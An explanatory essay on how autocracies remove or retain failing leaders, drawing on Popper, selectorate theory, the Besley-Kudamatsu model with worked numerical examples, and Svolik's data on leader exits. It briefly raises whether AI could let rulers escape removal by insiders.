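# How Autocracies Remove Failing Leaders, and Whether AI Could End That Check

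## What is a selectorate, and how can an autocracy correct its errors?

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) judged political systems solely by whether people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule, and had answered with the best men, the workers or the people as a whole. In *From the archives*, an article for The Economist, Popper (1988) rejected that question because any ruler may turn out badly, and a free people may even vote a tyrant into power. He asked instead how a country can get out of such a mistake. He supported dismissing governments by majority vote because he considered it the least bad procedure anyone had invented, not because he thought majorities were usually right.

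An autocracy is a state that does not choose its leader in regular, open and competitive elections. ("Authoritarian regime" and "dictatorship" mean much the same; the political scientist James Loxton told Mounk that "authoritarianism" is now shorthand for every non-democratic regime.) Autocrats still lose office, often to people who work for them, and sometimes nobody gets hurt. Would such a removal pass Popper's test?

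Whether a removal inside the palace meets Popper's test depends on which of his wordings one uses. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), in a passage that the blog post *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010) reproduces, requires that the rulers "can be dismissed by the ruled without bloodshed". A palace removal fails that test because the ruled have no part in it. Popper's essay for Der Spiegel, *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), uses looser wording, dividing all states by whether it is possible to get rid of a government without bloodshed. The essay allows for several ways of doing so, of which the ballot is the best. Read literally, this wording might include a party committee that votes out its chairman.

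That reading is generous. Popper wrote of removing a government, whereas insiders who depose a leader normally stay in government. His 1988 article also concerns how to constitute a state so that removal is possible, which requires a standing arrangement rather than a single successful removal. Popper objected even to benevolent dictators, because they would rob everybody else of their responsibility.

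An autocracy can therefore pass, at most, a weaker test: whether insiders can reliably replace a bad leader without violence while their own group stays in power. This test still matters because, as Popper argued in Der Spiegel, a government that others can remove has a strong incentive to keep people content, and loses that incentive once it feels safe. The same is true of an autocrat, except that the people to keep content are the few who could remove the leader.

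### The people an autocrat depends on

A ruler depends on other people to command the troops, run the ministries and collect the taxes. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, by the political scientist Milan Svolik, gives the example of Bashar al-Asad, an eye doctor who became president of Syria in 2000 after his father died. Asad inherited a coalition of his father's old comrades-in-arms, business elites and officials of the ruling Baath Party, and could not have governed without them. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in December 1989 when such people stopped obeying him. Protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force against the crowds, and within three days soldiers had Ceaușescu under arrest. Any argument that AI could make an autocrat irremovable depends on the premise that a ruler could get this work done without these people.

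Not everyone whom a ruler needs is equally dangerous. A tax clerk can work slowly; a general may be able to take the capital. The standard vocabulary for sorting these people comes from Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, set it out as four groups, each inside the one before:

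- the residents (N), meaning everyone who lives in the country;
- the selectorate (S), meaning residents who have a real say in choosing leaders and some prospect of joining a leader's circle of supporters;
- the winning coalition (W), meaning the supporters a leader must keep in order to stay in office;
- the leader (L).

In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate. In an autocracy it consists of people whose position lets them hope to make and break leaders, such as officers of a certain rank or the members of a single ruling party.

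The theory's predictions depend on the sizes of these groups. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the effect of the winning coalition's size with an example. A leader has $1,000 and could spend it on a public good, such as a working legal system, that brings every resident $20 worth of benefit. If the leader needs only ten supporters, they will prefer a private payment of $100 each. If the leader needs a hundred, the private payment shrinks to $10 and they would rather have the public good. At fifty supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. A leader with a small coalition therefore stays in power by paying its members privately, while everyone else goes without the public good.

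The size of the selectorate affects how loyal those supporters are. A challenger can promise a coalition member a place in the new coalition but cannot be held to the promise, and once in office will favour the people they like best. In the model, each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of being among them. If the coalition has ten places, a defector has an even chance of keeping the privileges with a selectorate of twenty, but only a one in a hundred chance with a selectorate of a thousand. When the chance is that low, supporters stay with the current leader, who can then pay them less. This is one explanation for why autocrats last about twice as long in office on average as democratic leaders, according to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith.

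The theory's logic is easier to accept than the statistics behind it. Clarke and Stone (2008) argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the theory's main empirical test, in a 2003 book, used a technique that leaves out relevant variables and so biases the results.

*Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) borrows the word "selectorate" and narrows it to mean the insiders who can depose the leader. Its model divides the population into two groups. The leader comes from the ruling group, which in practice is a party, an army, a family or a region that gains from holding power. The selectorate, made up of the members of this group who have a say in the matter, decides whether the leader stays. If it decides against the leader, a contest follows, and the other group may win. Some people in the other group can influence the contest, but they are not part of the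 selectorate because they cannot start one.

From here on, "selectorate" has this narrower sense, with the addition that the insiders also choose the successor if they keep power. An ordinary member of a ruling party belongs to the selectorate as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use the term, because party membership brings a chance of rising to a place near the top. In the narrower sense, that member is outside the selectorate unless the party really does let its rank and file vote a leader out. The selectorate and the winning coalition can overlap, and a defence minister will often belong to both, but being able to remove a leader is different from being someone whose support the leader must secure with rewards.

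The two theories also differ in how optimistic they are about the power of insiders. If a leader can stay in office by paying off a handful of supporters, there is no obvious reason for insiders' power to benefit the rest of the country. Besley and Kudamatsu answer that some policies benefit both insiders and everybody else, and that insiders will punish a leader who neglects those policies as long as they do not expect to lose power themselves as a result. They also find that bribery becomes less attractive to a leader as the number of insiders grows, which is similar to the result of the $1,000 calculation.

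### Changing a leader, a regime or a policy

When Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964, the regime survived, and the Communist Party ruled for over 25 more years. Romania lost both its leader and its regime in 1989. This difference matters a great deal to insiders. Those who want an incompetent ruler gone may still tolerate that ruler for decades if the likely alternative is the end of the party, the loss of their fortune or a trial.

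A ruler can also correct a failed policy and stay in office, as Lenin did in 1921 when the Soviet government stopped seizing peasants' grain and taxed them instead. Error correction in an autocracy is the ability to notice that a policy or a ruler is failing and to replace either one without the state collapsing. The essayist Samuel Kuypers reads Popper's test as a demand for peaceful error correction.

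Correction by the ruler is the less disruptive remedy, but the ruler has to hear the bad news and accept it. Egorov and Sonin (2024) report in *Authoritarian Institutions* that dictators almost always end up in an informational vacuum, surrounded by loyal and incompetent subordinates. The ministries and intelligence services that should gather information fail to do so, and dictators often organise them in ways that make failure likely. Ceaușescu offered Romanians higher salaries only after nearly a decade of severe shortages under his austerity programme, when he was already facing an angry crowd of about 100,000.

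Insiders can remove a ruler without his consent, so removal remains an option when he is the obstacle to correcting an error. But insiders judge by results, which may reflect bad luck more than bad government, and they cannot be sure that the next leader will be any better. Much of the value of removal may come from the threat of it, because a leader who expects to lose office after a failure has a reason to look for bad news early and change course before insiders remove him.

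### Personalist and institutionalised autocracies

The threat is credible in some autocracies and empty in others. In a personalist autocracy, such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein, one person or a very small circle holds power, and no party, army or council can restrain the leader. In an institutionalised autocracy, a party, army, council or legislature does limit the leader. Egorov and Sonin give the example of Mexico, where the Institutional Revolutionary Party was strong enough to ensure regular rotation at the top from 1930 to 1994. They regard succession as nearly unsolvable under personal rule, because a designated heir threatens the ruler but the regime is in danger without one. They say the Chinese Communist Party also solved this problem, but only from 1976 to 2019.

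That end date shows that an autocracy can move from one type to the other. In Svolik's account, a leader starts as first among equals and takes a little more power than the allies had agreed to. No court or other independent authority will enforce the bargain, and if the allies rebel, they might fail and could be killed, so they let it pass. Each successful grab makes the next one harder to resist, until the allies can no longer threaten the leader. Svolik calls an autocracy "contested" while the allies can still threaten the leader and "established" once they cannot. Stalin's rule was contested before the purges of the 1930s and established after them, and Mao Zedong's was contested before 1958 and established after.

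In Svolik's account, councils and politburos slow this process down mainly by making it visible. If a body meets on fixed dates under known rules about who sits on it and what it decides, others can see when a leader stops calling meetings or packs the membership. But whether members can restrain the leader depends on more than formal rules. A junta of generals with no written procedure may keep its leader in check because each of them commands troops, while a politburo that meets every week can fail to do so if its members are all too frightened to object.

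### How autocrats leave office

Stalin died of a stroke while still in power. Fidel Castro retired in 2008 after half a century ruling Cuba. Khrushchev's own colleagues removed him, a popular uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, and a foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein. Others have lost elections they expected to win, handed power to a son or been assassinated.

Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by what he calls nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, excluding interim leaders and those who held office for less than a day. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

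| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share of the 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik labels the first row "coup d'état", but it covers any forced removal by members of the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces, whether or not the army is involved. Insiders remain the most common cause when he excludes leaders who lasted less than a year. Popular uprisings account for about one case in ten.

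These figures show that insiders are the main danger to an autocrat who leaves office against the rules, but not that insiders act because a leader has governed badly. Ambition, fear of a purge and quarrels over spoils also cause coups, and plotters have good reason to claim a better motive afterwards. When Hafez al-Asad's faction seized control of Syria in 1970, it called the event the Corrective Revolution. Leaders who have already crushed their rivals rarely appear in the first row, because nobody near them is left to act. They tend to lose power through a stroke, an uprising or an invasion.

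*Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) separates exits through ill health, regular exits and irregular exits such as coups, and finds that the way leaders leave office also significantly affects what happens to them afterwards. Egorov and Sonin point out that where each new ruler executes the last, the practice becomes a rule that no one designed, and a leader in such a country will fight to the end.

Svolik's 68% figure excludes natural deaths, elections, hereditary successions and votes by a ruling body, because a leader who leaves in one of these ways may have agreed to it. Votes by a ruling body come closest to passing the weaker form of Popper's test, but the line between such votes and coups is not sharp. Svolik classes Khrushchev's removal as a coup, although his colleagues confronted him in the party's top council, the Central Committee then accepted his resignation in formal session, and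 he retired on a pension.

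## When will insiders remove a leader who governs badly?

When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they took little risk with the Communist Party's hold on power. The party had no organised rival, and they could expect to stay in government under his successor. In a weaker regime, the leader's fall may ruin everyone who served him. Besley and Kudamatsu built their model around this difference. The model shows when insiders would carry out a threat to remove a failing leader, and when that threat makes a selfish leader govern well.

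### The model

In the model, the ruling group, A, supplies the first leader, and everyone else belongs to group B. The game lasts two periods, and in each the leader makes two decisions.

The first decision is a policy choice that affects everybody equally, and the right choice depends on circumstances only the leader can see. If the leader chooses correctly, every citizen gains D; otherwise citizens gain nothing. The second decision divides public revenue between the groups. Leaders give their own group as much as the rules allow, so belonging to the ruling group is worth an extra T. Checks and balances make T smaller by limiting how unequal the division can be.

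A leader is either good or bad, and nobody else can see which. A good leader always chooses the policy that helps everyone. A bad leader can gain privately by choosing the wrong policy, for example by taking a bribe from a special interest. This gain varies, with an average of R, but it is always larger than D, so a bad leader with nothing to fear will take it. G(x) is the probability that the gain is no larger than x, and q is the probability that a newly chosen leader is good.

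The order of events is as follows:

1. The first leader learns how large the private gain is this time and sets policy.
2. Citizens find out whether they have gained D.
3. The selectorate keeps or removes the leader.
4. If it removes the leader, a candidate from each group competes for power. Group A's candidate wins with probability s, the security of the ruling group.
5. Whoever is now leader sets policy for the second period, and the game ends.

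The solution starts with the second and last period. Nobody can punish a leader afterward, so a good leader will deliver D in that period and a bad one will not.

Insiders can work this out in advance. If the first leader has failed to deliver D, they know he is bad, because a good leader would have delivered it. Keeping him means no benefit from policy in the second period, but they are sure of their spoils. Removing him brings a new leader who is good with probability q, which is worth qD on average. It also brings a 1 - s chance that group B takes over and the insiders lose T. They therefore remove a failing leader only if

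(1 - s)T < qD.

A leader who delivers D keeps his job. Insiders cannot be sure that he is good, since a bad leader may have behaved well out of fear. But he is at least as likely to be good as a stranger would be, and keeping him does not put the insiders' power at risk.

A bad leader has to weigh the private gain against what he would lose by being out of office. If he behaves well, he gets D now, and in the second period he can expect a private gain of R and his share of the spoils. If he takes the private gain now, he spends the second period as an ordinary member of group A, with qD on average from the next leader's policy and a 1 - s chance of losing T. He therefore behaves well when the private gain on offer is below D + R - qD + (1 - s)T. The probability of this is

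G(D + R - qD + (1 - s)T).

If the insiders would not remove him anyway, he takes the private gain every time, and the probability of good behaviour is zero.

### A worked example

Suppose q = 0.5, D = 10 and T = 20, and the private gain is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 30, so that R = 20. Replacing a failing leader then gives each insider better policy worth 5. Each insider can also expect to lose (1 - s) × 20 in spoils, which is less than 5 only if s is above 0.75.

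At s = 0.9, the expected loss of spoils is 2, so the insiders would remove a bad leader. He therefore behaves well if his private gain is below 10 + 20 - 5 + 2 = 27, which has a probability of 0.85. At s = 0.6, the expected loss is 8, so the insiders tolerate him and he never behaves well.

| Security of the ruling group (s) | Expected loss of spoils | Do insiders remove a failing leader? | Probability that a bad leader behaves well |
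|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | No | 0 |
| 0.75 | 5 | No | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | Yes | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 2 | Yes | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Yes | 0.75 |

The jump just above 0.75 is the model's main result. The slow decline after it occurs because a bad leader also belongs to the ruling group and loses out if his removal lets group B take over. This part of his punishment shrinks as the group becomes more secure, and disappears once it is completely secure. Besley and Kudamatsu find a similar double effect for checks and balances. A smaller T makes insiders more willing to remove a bad leader, but once they are willing, reducing T further gives him less to fear.

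The result applies only to policies whose benefits the leader cannot confine to insiders. Group B gets the smaller share of the revenue no matter how well the leader behaves.

Under personal rule, s is close to zero. Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled Guinea from independence in 1958 until he died in March 1984. The constitution gave the political bureau of his party 45 days to choose a successor, but eight days after his death young officers seized power without bloodshed and dissolved the party. Besley and Kudamatsu infer that the bureau had held power only because of Touré, and that its members probably expected to lose it if they removed him. This is plausible, but a coup in 1984 is weak evidence of how secure the party was in the 1960s.

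In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, political stability helps because insiders who feel secure are more willing to remove a leader who governs badly. This differs from the best-known argument for stability, in which the economist Mancur Olson compared a long-lasting ruler to a "stationary bandit", who helps the economy grow because he expects to tax it for years. The leader in Besley and Kudamatsu's model has no such motive. Egorov and Sonin object to Olson's argument because Hitler, Stalin and Mao had more power than almost any other rulers, and so the largest stake in their countries, yet led them into humanitarian disaster. This objection is weaker against Besley and Kudamatsu's model, because Stalin and Mao had secured themselves against removal by insiders.

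### Repression, bribery and safe retirement

So far, the leader has lost office whenever the insiders wanted him gone. Suppose he can instead stay in office by repressing the selectorate, which lowers his payoff by b. A bad leader then does better by taking the private gain and repressing the selectorate than by behaving well whenever the gain is above D + b.

At s = 0.9, a bad leader loses 17 if he is removed (the 20 he could expect to make in office, plus the 2 in spoils at risk, minus the 5 he would gain from better policy under a successor). If he would lose more than that by using repression to stay, he prefers to leave office, and the earlier result holds. If he would lose only 5 by using repression (b = 5), he behaves well only when the private gain is below 15, so the probability of good behavior falls from 0.85 to 0.25. If he would lose nothing, it falls to zero.

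When repression is this easy, making the ruling group more secure does not help. At b = 5, the probability is 0.25 whether s is 0.8 or 1. It then matters how hard it is to repress the insiders, and AI might make that easier.

A leader could also pay insiders to let him stay. Each would need at least what they expect to gain from his removal, which is qD - (1 - s)T, or 3 in the example. He would lose 17 by going, so he would pay five insiders a total of 15 but not six a total of 18. A large selectorate is harder to bribe because, as in the $1,000 example, the leader has to pay every member separately. Each insider's price also rises as they feel more secure. At s = 0.8, each would accept 1 and the leader could afford to bribe eighteen, while at s = 1 each would want 5 and he could afford only two.

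The prospect of prison after losing office gives a leader another reason to govern well, but it also gives one who has already governed badly a reason to fight to keep his job. Besley and Kudamatsu conclude that offering bad leaders an attractive exit can sometimes improve policy.

In the example with s = 0.9 and b = 5, a bad leader who has taken the private gain will repress the insiders, because he gives up 5 to keep 17. He would leave only if offered something worth more than 12, such as immunity and a pension. If he knows from the start that he can have a deal worth 13, the probability that he behaves well falls from 0.25 to 0.20. But if he does behave badly, he now leaves, and the country gets a successor with a 0.5 chance of being good instead of a second period under a leader who is certainly bad. Where leaders cannot repress or bribe the insiders, the same deal would only weaken the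 threat of removal.

The leader also has to believe the offer. In a model by Egorov and Sonin, a new ruler deciding whether to spare the old one considers how the old one treated his own predecessor. A fallen leader who has killed before is more dangerous alive, because he might return to power and kill again. They expect new rulers to kill their predecessors more often in dynastic monarchies than in military dictatorships, because it is hard to believe a prince who promises to give up a claim he was born with. The Soviet Union also had a bad record. Of the 40 people who joined its Politburo between 1919 and 1952, only Grigory Petrovsky left it during those years and survived. Khrushchev, by contrast, was given a pension when he was removed.

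### How the model ranks autocracies and democracies

In Besley and Kudamatsu's version of democracy, everyone votes, and an election is held after the first period even if group A is happy with its leader. The result depends heavily on how group B votes. If T is smaller than (1 - q)D, group B's voters will support a group A leader they know to be good, so a bad leader has a reason to imitate a good one. If T is larger, they vote for their own side whatever the leader does. A bad leader can govern well and still lose, so he has less reason to try.

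In the worked example, T is 20 and (1 - q)D is only 5, so the democracy is polarised. If each side has an even chance of winning, a bad leader behaves well with probability 0.375. That is lower than the 0.85 in the autocracy with s = 0.9, but higher than the zero in the autocracy with s = 0.6.

For a given T, Besley and Kudamatsu rank a democracy with responsive voters first and an autocracy with an effective selectorate second. A polarised democracy comes third, and an autocracy whose leader can fail without losing office comes last.

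If T in the example falls to 0.4, group B's voters become responsive, and a bad leader behaves well with probability 0.76 in the democracy, against 0.75 in an autocracy with s = 0.9. In the same autocracy, the probability is 0.85 when T is 20. An autocracy with few limits on how it divides the spoils can therefore outperform even a responsive democracy, which is how Besley and Kudamatsu explain the fastest-growing autocracies in their data. They still expect democracy to do better in most circumstances.

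This comparison of political systems measures only whether the leader delivers D. It ignores how unfairly revenue is divided and any value people place on political freedom. The secure autocracy performs well partly because its leader fears losing spoils that his group takes at the other group's expense.

### Fear of the other group and fear of losing a place

*The Control of Politicians in Divided Societies* (Padró i Miquel 2007) describes a similar fear in ethnically divided countries that have no settled procedure for succession. A ruler there can make his own supporters much poorer and still keep their support, even if they hate him, because the next ruler may be just as corrupt and favour a different group. Their support depends on how dangerous they believe a change of ruler would be, so he gains by exaggerating the danger.

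The two models differ on whether giving the other group a regular part in choosing leaders would help. In Padró i Miquel's model it would, because a ruler who needs that group's consent cannot exploit it at will. The ruling group then has less to fear from losing power, so it can discipline its leader. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, a say in choosing the leader does not protect a group's share of the revenue, because the group in office takes whatever the checks and balances allow. Wider participation therefore may not help if T is large.

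Some evidence suggests that T is often smaller than one might expect from either model. Egorov and Sonin cite research on Africa that found relatively large ruling coalitions in which ethnic groups had roughly proportional representation. If outsiders already receive a share of the spoils, insiders have less to fear from a change of leader. But government seats are an imperfect measure of who gets the money.

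Even when their group is certain to keep power, insiders may also stay loyal to a poor leader because a challenger from within the group may not need them after taking over, according to the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Besley and Kudamatsu's model leaves out this risk because every member of group A keeps T as long as the group stays in office.

Gilli and Li (2021), in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*, model an insider's risk of losing their place by having each new leader choose supporters at random. If the insider has a chance f of keeping a place worth P, they gain from backing a removal only if (1 - f)P is smaller than qD, the value of the better policy they expect from a change of leader. This is the same condition as before, except that the insider's own place is at risk instead of the group's power. If a place is worth 25 and the better policy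 is worth 5, f has to be above 0.8. A party can meet that condition if its officials keep their posts when the leader changes, but probably not if new leaders bring in their own people, however secure the party's rule.

Supporters may also doubt that a leader will pay them once the struggle is over. According to Egorov and Sonin, the economist Roger Myerson argued that a leader can win their trust by accepting limits on his authority. They then back him only as long as he observes those limits.

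### What insiders know about the leader

Insiders can hold a leader to such limits only if they notice when he breaks them. This is hard when he takes power a little at a time, as in Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009). They may have to judge from indirect signs, such as an unexpected promotion in the security services. If they act on weak evidence, they risk their lives over what may be a misunderstanding, but by the time they are sure, the leader may already be too strong to remove.

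In Svolik's account, insiders who want to remove a leader over a disastrous policy in his fifteenth year may have lost the chance to do so in his third year. Insiders in Besley and Kudamatsu's model do not have this problem, because they can see policy failures plainly and their power to respond never shrinks. Generous pay for insiders does not show that they can still remove the leader. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) stress that sharing power requires a way to enforce the deal as well as a division of the spoils.

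Gilli and Li argue that insiders can have less control over a leader when they know more about him. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, insiders judge a leader only by results. Gilli and Li suppose instead that insiders know whether he is good or bad. If they are in a strong position, they will remove a bad leader even after he has governed well, because they know he will take the private gain as soon as it is safe. A bad leader can foresee this, so he has no reason to govern well.

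In the worked example, at s = 0.9, insiders who see a good policy raise their estimate that the leader is good only from 0.50 to 0.54, but that is enough for them to keep him. If they already know he is bad, they gain 3 by removing him whatever he has done, so the probability that he behaves well drops from 0.85 to zero.

Gilli and Li add citizens who may revolt. Insiders who would probably lose their places under a new leader will remove a bad one only if his policy would otherwise provoke a revolt that a coup could prevent. This gives the leader a reason to govern well. Under these conditions, weak insiders discipline a leader better than strong ones, contrary to the usual conclusion. If revolt is easy enough, citizens rise up whatever the leader does, and he again has no reason to govern well.

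Gilli and Li offer this as one explanation for why rulers such as the last shah of Iran, Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe and Hosni Mubarak in Egypt began with promising reforms and later became corrupt and repressive. Over time, insiders learn what kind of leader they have, and he no longer benefits from behaving well. The explanation fits these cases only partly. Strong insiders who know that a leader is bad should remove him quickly, but the coup against Mugabe came in 2017, although Zimbabwe's economy was already collapsing by 1999.

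The argument also depends on the game ending after two periods. In a real party or army, if insiders depose a leader after a success, his successor learns that success will not protect him. Insiders who care about how the next few leaders behave therefore have a reason to keep even a leader they distrust, as long as he keeps succeeding.

### The difficulty of organising a removal

Besley and Kudamatsu's most important simplifying assumption is that insiders can organise a removal without difficulty. In their model the insiders all want the same thing, and the leader goes as soon as they decide he should. In reality somebody has to raise the idea first, with a colleague who might report it.

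At s = 0.9, each insider gains 3 from a successful removal, whether or not they took part. If the leader's police impose a loss of 100 on anyone they catch plotting, a risk of capture above 3 per cent outweighs that gain, even for someone whose help would be decisive. Every insider may therefore want the leader gone without any of them starting a plot. The problem is worse for a crowd than for a few officers. Egorov and Sonin note that this is an old explanation for why coups are more common than revolutions.

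A large selectorate, such as a committee of three hundred, is too big for a leader to bribe but also too big to plot in secret. Its members may need a regular meeting at which they can lawfully vote on the leader.

A leader can also deliberately make it harder for groups to unite against him. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), by Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, describes how a ruler can survive even when several groups want him gone. If one group moves against him, he punishes it and pays another to stay loyal. Each group expects this, so none of them moves, and he may never have to pay anyone. The method works best for rulers with money from natural resources or foreign aid. It could explain how a ruler like Mobutu Sese Seko stayed in power for decades while governing Zaire disastrously. On this account, making the ruling group more secure would not be enough to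 unseat such a ruler, because the groups would still have to trust each other.

Insiders may also fear that once they remove the leader, they will be eliminated next. Egorov and Sonin illustrate this with an example from their work with Acemoglu. Five members of a ruling body hold 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 units of power, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate the rest. The four weaker members hold 22 of the 42 units, so they could eliminate the strongest. But the three weakest would then hold 12 of the remaining 22 units, enough to eliminate the member with 10. That member expects this and refuses to join, and the other three are too weak to eliminate the strongest alone.

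Egorov and Sonin use the example to describe the end of Stalin's rule. The member with 10 units represents Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, whom Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin eliminated after Stalin died in 1953. Egorov and Sonin chose the numbers to fit the story, so the example doesn't test their theory, but it shows how a leader can be safe among colleagues who could easily outvote him.

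The model also leaves out luck. Its good leaders never fail, so one failure proves a leader bad. If harvests and world prices also affect how well a country does, insiders learn less from a bad year. If they still think there is a one in four chance that a failing leader is good, replacing him is worth 2.5 instead of 5, and they act only if s is above 0.875.

Finally, s is fixed in the model, but a leader can do a lot to change it. If s starts at 0.9, he only has to lower it to 0.75 to be safe from his own insiders. He can do this by weakening the party, setting its factions against each other or leaving no obvious successor. Egorov and Sonin list Egypt, Libya, Tunisia, Uzbekistan and Zimbabwe among the countries where ageing leaders this century went years without giving any power to a designated successor.

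## Do autocracies perform better when their leaders can be replaced?

Growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, compared average growth in income per person decade by decade from 1790. Autocracies averaged 1.0% a year and democracies 2.4%, but the standard deviation was 3.2 points for autocracies and 2.1 for democracies. At the tenth percentile, democracies grew by 0.1% a year, while autocracies shrank by 1.6%. The worst autocratic decades include China's during Mao's Great Leap Forward and Zaire's under Mobutu.

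Differences in whether autocracies can replace a failing leader might explain part of this spread. But people who argue that replaceable leaders govern better often merge three claims. The first is that autocracies do better when a party, council or legislature limits the ruler. The second is that they do better when they change leaders often. The third, which Besley and Kudamatsu's model supports, is that they do better when the ruler is under threat of removal. This threat is distinct from the other two, because a ruler can face strict limits on policy and still be impossible to remove, and a fully effective threat never has to be carried out. It is also harder to study, since researchers can count changes of leader and can try to grade the limits on a ruler, but they cannot observe how much a ruler fears removal.

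### Which autocracies succeed

Besley and Kudamatsu used a fixed rule to identify successful autocracies, so that they would not be picking cases to suit their theory. They used Polity, a data set that scores countries from -10 to 10 on how democratic they are, and treated a score of zero or below as autocratic. They divided each country's history into regimes, which are periods in which the way of choosing the executive, the limits on it and the scope for political participation all stayed the same. They kept only regimes that lasted at least five full calendar years, because a shorter one may have been lucky. This left 313 regimes with growth data, including democracies. An autocracy counted as successful if its average growth in income per person was above the 80th percentile of all 313.

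Thirty-five autocratic regimes reached the top fifth for economic growth. Besley and Kudamatsu's analysis of turnover covers 177 autocratic regimes, so that is roughly one in five, about what one would expect if regime type made no difference. The list includes China after 1976, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. It also includes North Korea, Liberia under the warlord Charles Taylor, and Equatorial Guinea after 1996, an oil producer that grew by 28% a year. Fast growth therefore doesn't reliably show that a government served its people.

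To rule out some other explanations, Besley and Kudamatsu ran three checks:

- They subtracted the country's average growth over all its regimes, in case its economy grew quickly under any government.
- They compared each regime with others that started at a similar income, because poor countries can grow quickly by catching up.
- They discounted regimes that lasted less than ten years and followed a three-year slump, because these may only have been recovering.

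Twenty-one of the 35 cases pass every check that applies to them. Singapore and Taiwan fail the first check because their economies grew quickly throughout the period. Equatorial Guinea and Liberia under Charles Taylor pass all three.

Oil does not explain the list as a whole. Among oil exporters, autocracies were less likely to succeed when prices were high. A rise of about $12 a barrel in the average price lowered the chance of success by about 25 percentage points. Besley and Kudamatsu say this fits their model because oil money raises T, the value of belonging to the ruling group, which makes insiders more afraid of losing power. But the result disappears when they count every net exporter of oil, however small, or when they analyse growth rates instead of which regimes made the list.

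They also compared each regime's life expectancy and primary school enrolment with what its income would predict. Twelve autocracies, each over a specific period, did well on at least two of the three measures (growth, health and education): Brazil, Chile, China, Cuba, Greece, Panama, Poland, Portugal, Romania, South Korea, Spain and Thailand.

Besley and Kudamatsu looked at five of the twelve in detail to see whether insiders could have removed the leader. They judge that Brazil, China and Romania fit the theory, and that Spain and South Korea do not.

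Spain is an awkward exception because it and Romania are the only regimes that pass every test for growth, health and education. Francisco Franco ruled from the end of the civil war in 1939 until he died in 1975. A 1947 law let him govern for life and choose his successor. His supporters included the army, the Catholic Church, monarchists and the Spanish fascists, but Besley and Kudamatsu found little evidence that any of them seriously challenged him. Franco nevertheless corrected a major error, his policy of economic self-sufficiency, which by the mid-1950s had produced deficits, inflation, strikes and student protests. In 1957 he appointed two technocrats as economic ministers, and he later accepted their plan to abandon the policy, although the plan went against his beliefs. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that he was responding to the protesters, or that he was a good leader as they define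 the term in their model. The second explanation could account for the success of any dictator, so it offers the theory little support.

In South Korea, Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961 and only narrowly won the presidential election of 1971, despite rapid growth. The next year he replaced direct elections with an electoral college that could re-elect him without limit and seems to have been a rubber stamp. The intelligence service had more power, but Park repeatedly purged its chiefs. Besley and Kudamatsu found little sign that anyone inside the regime could credibly threaten to oust him. His intelligence chief shot him dead in 1979, which shows that insiders can be dangerous to a leader even when they have no regular way to hold him to account.

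### What turnover can reveal

In an average year, a successful autocracy had a 13% chance of changing its leader, or about one change every eight years. An unsuccessful one had a 7% chance, or about one change every fourteen years. The rate for democracies was 26%. The gap between the two groups of autocracies is statistically significant, and it remains when Besley and Kudamatsu account for region and the decade in which a regime began. An increase of 0.11 leadership changes per year (one standard deviation) is associated with an 11-percentage-point increase in the probability of economic success. Excluding leaders who died, fell ill or killed themselves does not change the result.

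Leadership turnover does not predict success in health or education, or membership in the group of twelve. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that insiders may care less about public clinics and schools because they can pay for private ones. If so, their power to remove a leader benefits everyone else less.

Besley and Kudamatsu claim only a correlation. An economic boom may make a party confident enough to change its leader on schedule, or a competent party may manage both the economy and the succession well. The count also includes every change of leader, so it doesn't distinguish between a general who steps down when his term ends and one whose colleagues throw him out.

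Even a perfect count of removals would be a poor measure of how strong the threat of removal is, as the worked example in the previous section shows. In that example, half of all leaders are bad, and a bad leader faces removal only if he governs badly and the ruling group is secure enough to act. The table gives the results for the first period.

| Security of the ruling group (s) | Probability that insiders remove the leader | Probability that the country gets good policy |
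|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 1.0 | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Removals are rarest and policy is worst where insiders would never act. But once the threat of removal is credible, more removals go with worse policy, because insiders only remove a leader who has failed. An autocracy that almost never removes its leader could therefore be either the best or the worst governed. Besley and Kudamatsu recognise part of this problem, noting that their theory predicts a change of leader after bad performance within a single successful regime. Their figures of 13% and 7% compare different regimes, and are consistent with the theory only if most of the unsuccessful ones fit the table's first row.

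### When a ruler dies in office

A better test would measure s directly, by looking at what happens after a ruler dies of natural causes. Removals by insiders can't be used for this because insiders tend to act only when they expect to survive the consequences, whereas they don't choose when a ruler dies naturally. If the ruling group keeps power after his death, it was probably secure enough to have removed him, and if it collapses, its members had good reason to put up with him.

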